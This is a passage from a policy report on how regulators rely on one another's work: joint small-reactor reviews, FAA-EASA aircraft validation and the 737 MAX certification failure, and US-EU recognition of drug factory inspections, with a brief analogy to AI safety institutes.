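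Finland has since tried a variant that starts from a completed assessment. Its regulator examined the LDR-50, a small Finnish reactor for heating cities, then invited the Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian regulators to use that work in their own evaluations. According to World Nuclear News' *International safety assessments of Finnish, French SMRs*, the Polish regulator wanted to find out how far one country's assessment could support another's. Dalton (2026) reported in July, in *Finland's Regulator Publishes Joint Early Review Of Steady Energy Small Modular Reactor*, that the five regulators found no fundamental obstacle to developing the reactor. They did not aim for a joint position, and the result binds none of them.

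### The BWRX-300 in North America and Britain

The NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) signed a memorandum of cooperation on small and advanced reactors in August 2019. Their largest joint project concerns the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from the company now called GE Vernova Hitachi. Ontario Power Generation and the Tennessee Valley Authority, two publicly owned electricity companies, both planned to build it and agreed in 2022 to work together. The regulators therefore had the same design to review, with real customers and roughly matching schedules.

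NRC and CNSC's *Charter* (2022) for the project aims to reduce duplicated review, with the "ultimate goal" of joint safety reviews or "risk-informed acceptance of the other regulator's technical conclusions". It states that it is not an international agreement and does not change either country's requirements or licensing decisions. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) joined the memorandum in March 2024. The memorandum provides that each regulator "may" take the others' results into account, so the arrangement is reliance rather than mutual recognition.

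Vary (2026) told the NRC in *International Collaboration* that the working group had produced five joint reports on the BWRX-300 by July 2026. The reports covered the method for predicting conditions inside the containment after a pipe break, the steel-and-concrete structure of the containment and reactor building, the overall safety strategy, advanced construction techniques, and the fuel. For these reviews, companies often submit a short paper on one idea instead of a full design. The regulators publish their joint reports separately from licensing documents, so each regulator can still reach its own decision.

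Joint reviews of small reactors have also shared more information than MDEP. In *United States and Canada Cooperation on SMR Design Reviews*, Eaton, Naraine and colleagues describe working groups whose members see the same documents and work as one technical staff. If one regulator relies on a document for licensing, the company must give it to every participating regulator, even if it is proprietary. This is much easier to arrange when two or three regulators deal with one willing company.

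### Months saved on a fuel review

Eaton and colleagues, who work for the two regulators, also give the clearest estimate of the staff effort saved. Ontario Power Generation planned to use GNF2 fuel, which the NRC had already reviewed. Drawing on those reviews reduced the CNSC staff's effort by "on the order of months". The NRC also gave the CNSC input files for its computer models of the BWRX-300, so CNSC staff could check calculations without building the models themselves.

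The fuel estimate is rough. It refers to effort, gives no total for comparison, and concerns work that the NRC had already finished. The saving may not have made the review finish any sooner. Joint reviews also save effort by letting the company answer one set of questions from both regulators, but there is no comparable estimate for that. Vary says the joint reports helped the CNSC review Ontario Power Generation's construction application in a "timely and efficient" way, but gives no number. The CNSC granted the construction licence in April 2025. The NRC was still reviewing the Tennessee Valley Authority's application in May 2026.

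Help from foreign regulators explains only part of the speed of the British review of the BWRX-300. The government asked for the review in January 2024, and the regulators finished in December 2025. In World Nuclear News' *GE Vernova Hitachi SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*, ONR's Rob Exley called it the quickest such assessment completed to date. He credited the American and Canadian regulators, but also the quality of the company's documents and lessons from earlier reviews. The company had also chosen a two-step assessment, which left out the third, more detailed step. ONR's *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 summary report* adds that its staff saved some time by not repeating work they had done between 2013 and 2017 on the ABWR, an older relative of the design.

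Foreign work helped. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) mentions the joint review of construction techniques and a detailed Canadian study of how reliably the BWRX-300 would shut down. Britain then chose a different reactor for its first small-reactor project, and ONR greatly reduced its part in the work in 2026. A smaller group with better-matched schedules is still exposed to the kind of commercial changes that disrupted MDEP.

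### The two-year target

On 15 September 2025, the American and British regulators renewed an older agreement and added more ambitious commitments. ONR's *Nuclear regulators renew transatlantic collaborative agreement* (2025) sets targets of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site. The regulators will each lead on parts of a review and "mutually recognise" the results. If one has already assessed a design, the other will accept as much of that work as it can. Each still has to carry out "appropriate due diligence" and make its own decision, so the arrangement is closer to reliance than to mutual recognition as other industries practise it.

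By early 2026, there were few results to judge. ONR had begun rewriting its guidance, planned to publish the changes in April, and was still working out procedures with the NRC. Even a two-year review that began on the day of the agreement would not be due until September 2027.

The SMR-300, from the American company Holtec, may provide an early test. ONR was the first regulator to make a formal judgement on the design, and Holtec has begun applying to build two of the reactors in Michigan, so the NRC could draw on a finished British assessment. In May 2026, however, the NRC's *Collaborative Projects* still described the two regulators as exchanging information on the design.

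Even if reviews become faster, cooperation may not be the reason. In July 2025, two months before the agreement, the NRC cut its review schedule for a construction application by the American company TerraPower from 26 months to 19, and it had no British review of that reactor to draw on.

Targets like these could also weaken a regulator's independence. A regulator that is running late can catch up by accepting a foreign assessment it would otherwise have questioned. The political setting adds to the pressure, because the agreement was part of a partnership between the two governments and companies announced reactor projects around the same time. NRC's *U.S., U.K. Nuclear Regulators Renew, Expand Cooperation* (2025) presents the agreement as support for a "whole-of-government effort" to modernize licensing. *UK US nuclear deal challenges and opportunities explained* (2025), a note by the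 law firm HSF Kramer, says each regulator gains "expanded influence" within the other's process, though it does not present this as a danger.

The regulators reply that they will keep their standards and continue to decide independently. ONR points out that the memorandum with the NRC and CNSC does not change national law or restrict any regulator's decisions. This answers the worry about legal authority better than the worry about time. If ONR is 22 months into a review and finds an American calculation unconvincing, it can legally reopen the question, but doing so will probably make it miss the target.

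## Aircraft: accepting another authority's certificate

Aviation authorities have gone much further than reactor regulators. When an American company wants to sell a new jet in Europe, the European authority starts from the American approval and examines only selected parts of the design. A binding agreement between the governments requires this. The arrangement spares both sides much repeated work, but the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when the first review is poor.

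An aircraft needs a type certificate, which covers the design, and a certificate of airworthiness, which covers the individual aircraft. The authority in the country responsible for certifying the design, called the state of design, does the full review. Every other country that registers aircraft of that type issues its own type certificate, usually by validating the original. Validating means checking that the design is as safe as the second country's rules require.

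The 1944 Chicago Convention sets binding minimum standards for aircraft, and many pairs of governments have also made agreements that simplify validation. By 2014 the United States had safety agreements with 48 countries, as Carson, Nichols and Mirmiran report in *A Framework for International Regulatory Efficiency to Accelerate Nuclear Deployment* (2023).

### The agreement between the United States and the EU

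The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones. They cooperate under an agreement between the US government and the EU. The details are in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, under which each authority "shall give the same validity" to the other's certifications as to its own. The current version, Revision 7, took effect in November 2023, and the authorities amended it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

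How much the second authority does depends on what it has to approve.

| Procedure | What the second authority does | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Nothing; the company doesn't even apply | Minor design changes, repairs, standard equipment |
| Streamlined validation | Issues its own approval without any technical review | Simpler major changes that need a new or revised certificate |
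| Technical validation | Examines selected parts of the design, then issues its own approval | New aircraft types, major changes with sensitive or unusual features |

"Acceptance" means more for aircraft than it does for test data, because the second authority adopts the first one's conclusion as well as its results. Acceptance and streamlined validation are both forms of mutual recognition. Technical validation is closer to reliance, except that the second authority has a duty to use the first one's work as much as possible.

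The procedures classify every application as "basic" or "non-basic", and only non-basic applications get a technical validation. A new type of aircraft is always non-basic. A major change to an existing type is non-basic if, for example, it affects anything on the second authority's list of "safety emphasis items", involves a new exemption from the rules, or involves a special condition (an extra requirement for a feature that the ordinary rules don't cover).

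These lists name the subjects that each authority wants to examine for itself. EASA's list for large American aircraft is 20 pages long, and recent additions include multicore processors and the danger of running off the runway. The FAA's list for European aircraft includes icing from unusually large supercooled drops. An authority can add a subject based on a data-based risk assessment or because it is already acting on a known safety problem. In its list, the FAA also advises the second authority to leave an item to the first once both understand the guidance on it well.

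### One certificate, step by step

Suppose an American company has designed a new business jet and wants to sell it in Europe. The FAA reviews the whole design under American rules. The company also applies for European validation through the FAA. The FAA checks that the agreement covers the jet, classifies the application as non-basic because the type is new, and sends the package to EASA.

EASA then decides how far to get involved. Its pilots may fly the jet to become familiar with it, and its specialists may write up concerns that the company has to resolve. For other European requirements, the FAA can check the design and recommend a finding, which EASA must give the same weight as its own. EASA then issues its type certificate. When the first European customer buys a jet, the FAA certifies that that individual aircraft matches the approved design, and the customer's country can register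 it.

A year later the company replaces a reading lamp. This is a minor change, so the FAA's approval is valid in Europe immediately, and EASA may never hear of it. Then the company changes the flight control software. If this affects an item on EASA's list, EASA examines that part of the change.

The FAA classifies these changes, and it might label too many as basic. EASA therefore audits a sample of basic approvals afterwards and can ask for the complete application package. It uses the results to improve the lists and staff training. It may use them to reopen an earlier approval only if it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules. The authorities must also tell each other about important changes in their laws, organization or delegation of work, because each relies on the other's system as well as its individual decisions.

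Both authorities keep a right to information about the design, and the procedures have separate provisions for trade secrets and for freedom-of-information requests. These rules are more settled than those the reactor regulators had in MDEP.

### What validation saves

Validation was always meant to be narrower than the original review. When the FAA and EASA revised their procedures in 2017, the FAA said that they typically "do not completely duplicate" each other's certification, according to ISHN's *U.S., Europe update aviation safety agreement* (2017). The revision removed several kinds of review. It made the acceptance of repair designs general, lifted the last restrictions on accepting standard equipment, and moved many piston engines and propellers into the basic class. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) describes the revision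 as the first milestone in a longer plan to reduce validation work.

The authorities have agreed to measure the effect. For basic projects, each must record the number of applications and the time from application to approval. For non-basic projects, it must also record the hours its staff spend and, for new types, the hours of test flying and the number of new written concerns. A joint board reviews the figures every year. The reactor programmes lacked this information, but few of the figures are public, so outsiders can't tell how many hours the agreement saves.

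The saving is clearer for accepted changes than for new types. An airliner may go through many small changes and repairs over its life, and the second authority spends no time reviewing those it accepts. For a new type, the saving depends on how many subjects the second authority chooses to examine. The second approval can come quickly. The FAA and EASA both certified the Gulfstream G800, an American business jet, in April 2025, but Canada did not certify it until February 2026.

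### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner. Its engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added a system called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

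A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, twelve minutes after take-off, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had reacted to a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. Authorities around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019.

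The FAA had approved the design in 2017, but it had not done all the checking itself. Under a scheme called organization designation authorization, the agency lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. The FAA has far fewer engineers than the industry it regulates, and Boeing's staff know their own aircraft best. The risk is that these employees have to judge the work of the company that pays them.

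Foreign authorities then relied on the FAA. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the Canadian Press for paNOW's *Fact File* (2026) that Canada "essentially rubber-stamped" the MAX. Many countries had approved the plane, but their approvals added little protection if they all rested on the same American review and parts of that review took place inside Boeing. An AI safety institute could have a similar problem if it relied on a partner's assessment that was based mostly on the developer's own test results.

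The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight control system. The panel included the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). Several of these authorities had an interest in the findings because they had let the MAX fly in their own countries.

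On 11 October 2019, the panel reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The specialists knew too little about MCAS partly because Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators on it, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who were doing certification work for the FAA.

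The aviation trade publication AIN (2019) highlights a further finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Delegation can work if the regulator knows which parts of a design are dangerous and assesses those itself. The FAA didn't know enough to identify those parts, and a foreign authority reading the FAA's file would have been in an even worse position.

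The lists of safety emphasis items have the same weakness, because they direct the second authority to subjects that it already considers risky or where its rules differ. A new system that the manufacturer presents as a small aid to handling may not draw attention under any of the listed items. No one can say whether a fuller European or Canadian review in 2017 would have caught the problem. The panel examined the FAA's process, so its findings contain much less about what the foreign authorities had checked.

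### After the grounding

EASA reviewed the redesigned MAX itself rather than simply adopting the FAA's conclusion that it was safe. It examined MCAS, the rest of the flight control system, and how crews cope when several warnings go off together, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021 with slightly different instructions. The 737's stall warning shakes the pilot's control column. Unlike the FAA, EASA allowed crews to stop a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker.

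The crashes also changed how other authorities treat new American aircraft. The aviation training company Sassofia (2026) says that EASA was moving towards very little involvement in American designs before the crashes, but now looks much more closely at new Boeing types such as the 777X, particularly at flight controls, cockpit electronics and how pilots interact with them. This is not EASA's own account, but it fits what happened in Canada. Gradek says Canadian officials now want to go through American designs "like a fine-tooth comb", and that certification there takes longer, partly for this reason and partly because experienced staff have left.

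The written rules changed much less than the practice. Revision 7, which took effect more than four years after the second crash, still contains the "same validity" principle, EASA's recognition of the FAA's delegation system, and the aim of reducing the second authority's involvement. EASA could become stricter without renegotiating any of this because technical validation had always let it decide how closely to look. Without that discretion, EASA would have had to either trust the FAA as before or break the agreement.

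### The Gulfstream dispute

Closer checking by one country can look like protectionism to another. By early 2026, Canada had not certified four business jets from Gulfstream, an American company that competes with the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier. The FAA had certified the G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025.

Gradek attributes the delay to worries about ice in the fuel system, an obvious concern in Canada. The FAA had exempted the jets from its fuel-icing rule so that Gulfstream could certify them first and deal with the icing later. The company has until the end of 2026 to prove that the G700 and G800 work properly when ice may form in the fuel system, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. Canada's hesitation was not unusual. Under the procedures between the United States and the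 EU, a new exemption is one of the grounds on which the second authority may review a design change itself.

On 29 January 2026, President Trump announced on social media that the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and "all aircraft made in Canada" until Canada certified the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft (AIN, 2026). More than 5,000 Canadian-made aircraft were then registered in the United States. ch-aviation pointed out that the president had no direct legal power to decertify any of them, because certification is the FAA's job.

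Canada's transport department replied that it was working with the FAA and both manufacturers to settle the matter while protecting safety. It certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February, 25 days after the threat. Gulfstream had not yet met the FAA's condition on icing. Steven MacKinnon, the transport minister, denied that American pressure had influenced the approvals. The department may have been close to finishing anyway, but after waits of up to seven years, the threat very likely affected the timing.

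The United States never carried out the decertification or took any other action against Bombardier. In September, during a wider tariff dispute, Trump threatened to ban the company's sales and repeated a complaint that Canada had blocked Gulfstream. He had earlier said the delay lasted ten years, although none of the four jets had held an American certificate for that long. In October he dropped the threat to ban sales too, after learning that Bombardier employs people in Kansas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026).

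Nobody in this dispute had found a fault in a Canadian aircraft. The American government threatened to stop recognizing the certificates of one company's safe aircraft in order to speed up a safety decision about another company's. Such a threat is powerful because airlines and manufacturers have built their businesses assuming that foreign certificates will last. It also weakens the second authority's main protection against a mistake like the MAX, its freedom to withhold approval until it is satisfied.

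### Copying the model for reactors

Reactor companies have long wanted a similar system. The World Nuclear Association's *Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management*, an industry report from 2013, recommended learning from aviation's binding minimum standards, type certificates and agreements to accept them. It also praised the arrangements that follow certification. An aircraft's original designer helps to deal with safety problems throughout the life of the type, and when the authority in the state of design orders a correction, other authorities apply it to their own fleets.

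Reactor designers have no comparable lifelong role, so plants of the same model grow less alike over time. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach* (2013) gives the example of emergency vents on boiling water reactors of the type that failed at Fukushima. Each operator had improved them according to its own preferences.

The World Nuclear Association's later report, *Harmonization of Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing: Lessons Learned from Transport* (2020), draws on the nuclear industry's own experience with containers for shipping radioactive material. Countries have based their rules for these containers on a common international model since 1961. An early version required some containers to survive the "maximum credible accident", and experts argued about what that meant. In 1963 they replaced the phrase with defined tests and pass marks, which made it much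 easier for one country to accept another's conclusion.

The report's best evidence is the approval history of the DN30, a protective package for cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The French regulator approved it in December 2018, and the Netherlands and Sweden each validated the French certificate within six weeks, mostly by checking the paperwork. The US Department of Transportation validated it in October 2019, but only for imports and exports. The company needed a separate certificate from the NRC to use the package for journeys within the United States, and getting it took about eleven months.

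Britain and France went further in 2006 and agreed to accept each other's approvals of certain packages. Their regulators were supposed to meet regularly to make sure they still understood the rules the same way. They held too few meetings, and the agreement ended. The association regards a reactor as far more complex than a package, so recognition of reactor designs would presumably need even more such meetings.

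The 2020 report proposed an international panel of regulators to recommend common, quantitative requirements for each reactor technology. Regulators would then accept one another's approvals as evidence of safety, while keeping the right to refuse. Three years later, Carson and colleagues made a financial case for this approach. They estimated that one country's review of a design costs about $60 million in fees and another $180 million to $240 million in the company's own work, so four separate reviews cost roughly $1 billion. The estimate for the company's own work is only the fees multiplied by three or four, and it comes from the industry that pays those fees.

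Carson and colleagues also lowered the industry's ambitions. An earlier plan ended with an international design certificate. They call this unrealistic, at least in the short term, because aviation hasn't achieved one after many decades. They stress that aviation's rules are not fully uniform and that countries can still add requirements when they validate a certificate. They suggest looking at aviation's method again once small groups of regulators have learned to use each other's reviews.

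Reactor regulators have not adopted the aircraft approach for several reasons. Each country has built its own detailed reactor rules over decades, whereas Canada bases its rules for large aircraft on the American ones. Some governments would have to change their laws before their regulators could adopt foreign conclusions, and there are still obstacles to sharing design information.

Countries also have a stronger incentive to accept foreign certificates for aircraft than for reactors. Aircraft cross borders every day, so a country that refused all foreign certificates would soon have trouble running an airline. A reactor stays in one place, and if it fails, the people who live around it suffer most. Their government has good reason to want its own regulator's opinion, even if that makes the review slower.

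The 2025 agreement between the US and Britain comes closest so far, but it doesn't require either regulator to accept the other's work. In April 2026, regulators and companies met in Warsaw to discuss how to license reactors more efficiently, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Improving licensing to enable timely nuclear deployment* (2026).

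## Medicines: recognising inspections and sharing reviews

Medicines regulators inspect drug factories as well as deciding whether drugs are safe and effective. The rules for these factories, called good manufacturing practice, cover areas such as raw materials, record-keeping, test laboratories and handling bad batches. Regulators have found inspections much easier to share than approvals. An inspection mostly produces facts about a factory, while an approval depends on how a country weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. According to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), all the current mutual recognition agreements on medicines include good manufacturing practice.

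The United States and the EU have twice agreed to recognize each other's factory inspections. The 1998 agreement never became fully operational, but its 2017 replacement did.

### The 1998 attempt

The first agreement covered several kinds of product, including telecommunications equipment and pleasure boats, and had an annex on medicine factories. During a three-year transition that began in December 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was to assess the inspection systems of all 15 countries then in the EU. If it found a country's system equivalent to its own, it would normally endorse that country's inspection reports.

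The two sides had not settled some basic questions. The annex contained two definitions of good manufacturing practice, according to Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Pharmaceutical Product Inspections* (2017). In 1999 Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the FDA had not yet decided how to judge whether a European system was equivalent. The FDA expected the transition and the first year of operation to cost about $10 million, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff. The GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* says the FDA's cost figures were rough because the agency didn't track the time staff spent on the agreement.

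The trade article *End of TTIP?* reports that after several joint inspections, the FDA proposed to recognize inspections by only some EU member states, and the EU refused. Both positions were reasonable, since the FDA didn't want to rely on inspectors it doubted, and the EU runs a single market in which members accept one another's inspections. According to the trade magazine PharmTech, the two sides also disagreed about how far to protect companies' confidential information. Doubts about inspectors' competence grew when ten more countries joined the EU in 2004.

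### Why the FDA tried again

By the 2010s the FDA had a stronger reason to want an agreement. Dara Corrigan, a senior FDA official, reported in *Remarks of Dara Corrigan* (2017) that the agency carried out an average of 43% of its foreign inspections in the EU from 2011 to 2015. Only 5% of these inspections found problems serious enough to require official action, about the same as in the United States. In 2016 the figure was 14% in India and 22% in China, where the number of factories was growing quickly. Corrigan estimated that if the FDA had left European factories to European inspectors that year, it could have almost doubled its inspections in India and China.

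A 2012 law gave the FDA clear authority to recognize inspections by foreign governments. Under the U.S. Code's *Recognition of foreign government inspections*, the agency may do so once it has carried out the reviews and audits it considers necessary and determined that a government can conduct inspections that meet American requirements.

"Capable" turned out to be an easier test than "equivalent" because the FDA no longer had to compare two whole regulatory systems. It could ask whether a particular group of inspectors would find what its own inspectors would find. Under the new annex, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), a capable authority need not follow the same procedures as the FDA. The EU still assessed the FDA for "equivalence", but used the word only to mean that the systems are "sufficiently comparable".

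Talks began in May 2014 as part of a proposed trade deal between the US and the EU. Corrigan says they soon became a discussion between regulators about how to make the 1998 annex work. That shift probably saved the annex, because the trade deal stalled. The two sides completed the new version of the annex on 2 March 2017.

### Auditing 28 inspectorates

Each EU country has its own inspectorate for medicine factories, with its own funding and conflict-of-interest rules, so the FDA decided to assess each inspectorate separately.

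EU countries already audited one another's inspectorates, so the FDA sent experts to observe those audits instead of creating its own. In American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, the agency explains that the audits use 78 indicators from an international scheme to which it also belongs. The observers also watched each inspectorate inspect a drug factory.

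According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA observed one audit in 2014 and seven in 2015, with another 18 planned for the next two years. FDA slides published by AFDO (2020) show that the agency finished its scheduled observations in June 2017. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that the FDA covered the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU.

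Each country also had to send the FDA a package containing the audit report, four inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors who did those inspections, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, the inspectorate's procedures, and a list of the factories it supervised. Two FDA teams reviewed the packages, and each had 70 days from receiving a translation to reach a decision. The EU's job was simpler because it had only one authority to assess. It audited the FDA, compared the two sets of rules, and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were good enough.

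The annex also resolved the old argument about recognizing only some countries. It would start operating once the FDA had assessed eight inspectorates, but it would end on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed every EU inspectorate by then, provided that they had sent their documents on time. The FDA could therefore begin with the inspectorates it trusted most, while the EU had a guarantee that the FDA would assess the others too.

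Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The FDA recognized another 12 countries in 2018 and the last eight in 2019. The FDA had observed an audit in Germany in May 2015 but didn't recognize the German inspectorates until 26 June 2019. Slovakia came last, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

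A deadline like this puts pressure on the assessor to pass the weakest candidates. The FDA could avoid this by recognizing an inspectorate for some factories and not others. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. Slovakia's covers only factories that make a single chemically synthesized active ingredient for drugs taken by mouth. Without such limits, the FDA would have had to recognize Slovakia's inspectorate for every factory or not at all.

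Each recognised inspectorate must be audited again every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audit. Either side can suspend recognition of an authority if it gives reasons.

### Sharing unredacted reports

An inspection report may describe exactly how a company makes its product. By 2016 the FDA had been receiving complete European reports for years, but it could not send complete ones back because its policy prevented it from sharing trade secrets (NovaMedica, 2016).

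In August 2017 the FDA, EMA and the European Commission made new confidentiality commitments that cover trade secrets. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, reports that the FDA also had to sign a commitment with each EU country before sharing unredacted reports with it. The European bodies may pass American trade secrets on to national regulators, but must promptly tell the FDA and tell the recipients what kind of information they are receiving. According to the text published by the FDA, the commitment is not meant to create legal rights or obligations.

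A binding agreement requires regulators to recognize each other's inspections, but they share confidential information under promises between agencies. The reactor regulators in MDEP exchanged documents under similar promises, but the terms differed between members. The medicines regulators could agree on common terms more easily because they needed much the same kind of document from everyone, an inspection report.

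### What happens to a factory

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes tablets for the American market and is due for a routine inspection. The FDA can ask the Irish regulator for its latest inspection report, which must arrive within 30 days. If the report contains the information the FDA needs, no American inspector needs to visit. If it doesn't, the FDA can ask the Irish regulator to inspect the factory and look at particular issues. The Irish regulator has 15 days to say whether it will. If it declines, the FDA can inspect the factory itself, and the Irish regulator may join the inspection.

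Under the annex, accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. If the Irish inspectors report that the factory failed to investigate three bad batches, the FDA decides how to respond. In this respect the agreement, despite its name, is more like accepting laboratory data on chemicals than fully recognising another regulator's approvals.

The FDA can also reject a report in specific circumstances, for example if the report is inconsistent or patients have complained about the product, but it has to explain why. Both sides keep the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory at any time, as long as they give written notice. The annex describes such inspections as an "exception from the normal practice" but does not limit their number.

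GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives several reasons why the FDA still inspects factories in Europe. A European inspection may have covered different products or processes. A confidential informant may have contacted the FDA, or the case may be likely to go to court. Some products, such as sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste, count as drugs only in the United States, so European medicines inspectors don't cover them. European regulators are also sometimes too busy to do an inspection the FDA has asked for.

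### How many inspections the agreement replaced

The figures for medicines are much better than any the reactor regulators published. According to Abdoo, by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European regulators had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. According to an FDA report quoted in the trade article *MRA*, the agreement let the agency cut its routine EU inspections by 25% in 2019.

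According to GAO, the FDA used about 100 reports in place of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. In 2023 the FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections itself, so the agreement replaced roughly one inspection in six.

The FDA's inspections by country also suggest a real effect. Germany is the only EU country that GAO lists separately, and the FDA recognized Germany's inspectorates near the end of fiscal year 2019.

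| Country | FDA inspections, 2019 | FDA inspections, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 20 | −71% |
| Canada | 70 | 33 | −53% |
| China | 167 | 90 | −46% |
| Japan | 51 | 32 | −37% |
| India | 305 | 212 | −30% |
| Switzerland | 29 | 37 | +28% |

The pandemic and a shortage of inspectors reduced FDA inspections almost everywhere, so the agreement can't explain the whole decline in Germany. Inspections in Canada fell by half without any such agreement. But they fell most steeply in Germany, as one would expect if the agreement was working. The agreement with Switzerland came into force only in 2023.

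The table also shows that by 2023 the FDA had not achieved its larger aim of moving inspectors from Europe to India and China. Its inspections in those countries rose between 2017 and 2019, according to RAPS, but by 2023 they had fallen well below the 2019 level. In June 2024, four of the seven inspector positions at the FDA's office in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. The agreement saved the FDA work, but the agency was losing inspectors at the same time. Without the agreement, it would presumably have inspected even fewer factories in Asia.

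GMP Publishing's *FDA* gives a record 198 inspections under the recognition agreements in fiscal year 2024. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives only 61 for 2025, although by then the FDA also had agreements with the UK and Switzerland. The reason for the drop is unclear. The FDA did more of its own inspections that year, but nearly all of the increase was in the United States. In 2021 and 2022, the FDA used fewer European reports because European regulators were doing fewer inspections, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA trusts its partners less.

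The FDA is using partners' inspections more often when it decides whether to approve new drugs, and did so a record 69 times in 2025. Congress had amended the law in 2022 to explicitly mention inspections before approval.

European companies report a similar trend. The industry association EFPIA found 25% fewer inspections than in 2015–2019 in its *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026), and took this as a sign that reliance was working. The survey covers inspectors from many countries, so the US–EU agreement can explain only part of the decline. The companies also describe some rather petty obstacles. A regulator may refuse to rely on a report because the scope is worded slightly differently or the term "pre-approval inspection" is missing. Some agencies have internal guidance that requires their own inspectors to visit every five years, whatever other agencies have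 found.

The EU normally requires companies to retest each batch of imported medicine after it arrives. Since 11 July 2019, the agreement has also let companies skip this for medicines made and tested in the United States. The exemption could begin only when the FDA had recognized every EU country, which gave companies and governments another reason to want the last few assessments finished.

The FDA spent five years on the assessments, but there is no published total of staff hours to compare with the inspections it avoided. Abdoo notes that the National Academies found a "surprising lack of data" on recognition agreements in general, including some that were many years old.

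### What stayed outside

The agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma. Corrigan explained in 2017 that both sides had to protect the supply of vaccines and preferred to go step by step. Under the annex, they were to consider by July 2022 whether to include these products. The FDA put the question off until July 2025, and in June 2026 EMA still described it as something to decide later. The agreement also excludes human blood and tissues, advanced therapies such as gene therapy, and drugs still in clinical trials.

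Recognition for veterinary medicines took a long time because many countries have a separate agency for them, which the FDA also had to assess. Recognition began in May 2023 with 16 countries. The FDA completed the last assessment on 29 May 2026, more than nine years after the two sides agreed on the annex.

Recognition is mandatory only for inspections that a regulator does on its own territory. If French inspectors visit a factory in India, the FDA may use their report but doesn't have to. The FDA began using such reports in March 2020. It used about 30 in fiscal year 2021 but fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less. Since October 2025, EU countries have been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, case by case. The limit on mandatory recognition is unfortunate because both sides most need extra inspectors in India and China, where they may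 well visit the same factory. On two unannounced inspections in India, FDA staff found another country's inspectors already there.

### Project Orbis: reviewing cancer drugs together

Under the agreement on inspections, each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. In May 2019 the FDA's cancer centre started Project Orbis, which lets several regulators review a drug at the same time. Its first partners were Australia and Canada. Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland had joined by the middle of 2020, and the UK joined in January 2021.

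Orbis relies on existing confidentiality agreements between the regulators rather than a treaty, and each regulator applies its own law. The FDA coordinates the selection of drugs, focusing on those likely to make a large difference to patients.

A company that agrees to take part in Orbis applies to each country separately. In the fullest form of cooperation, it applies to the partners within about a month of applying to the FDA. FDA reviewers often add their assessment to a shared document in which the company sets out its position, and the partners can read it during the review. The regulators also discuss the drug in joint calls, where one can raise a problem that the others have missed. Each regulator then makes its own decision, in its own time. If the company applies to a partner later, the regulators have less opportunity to work together. Once the FDA has approved the drug, there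 is no joint review, and the partner receives the finished FDA review to rely on.

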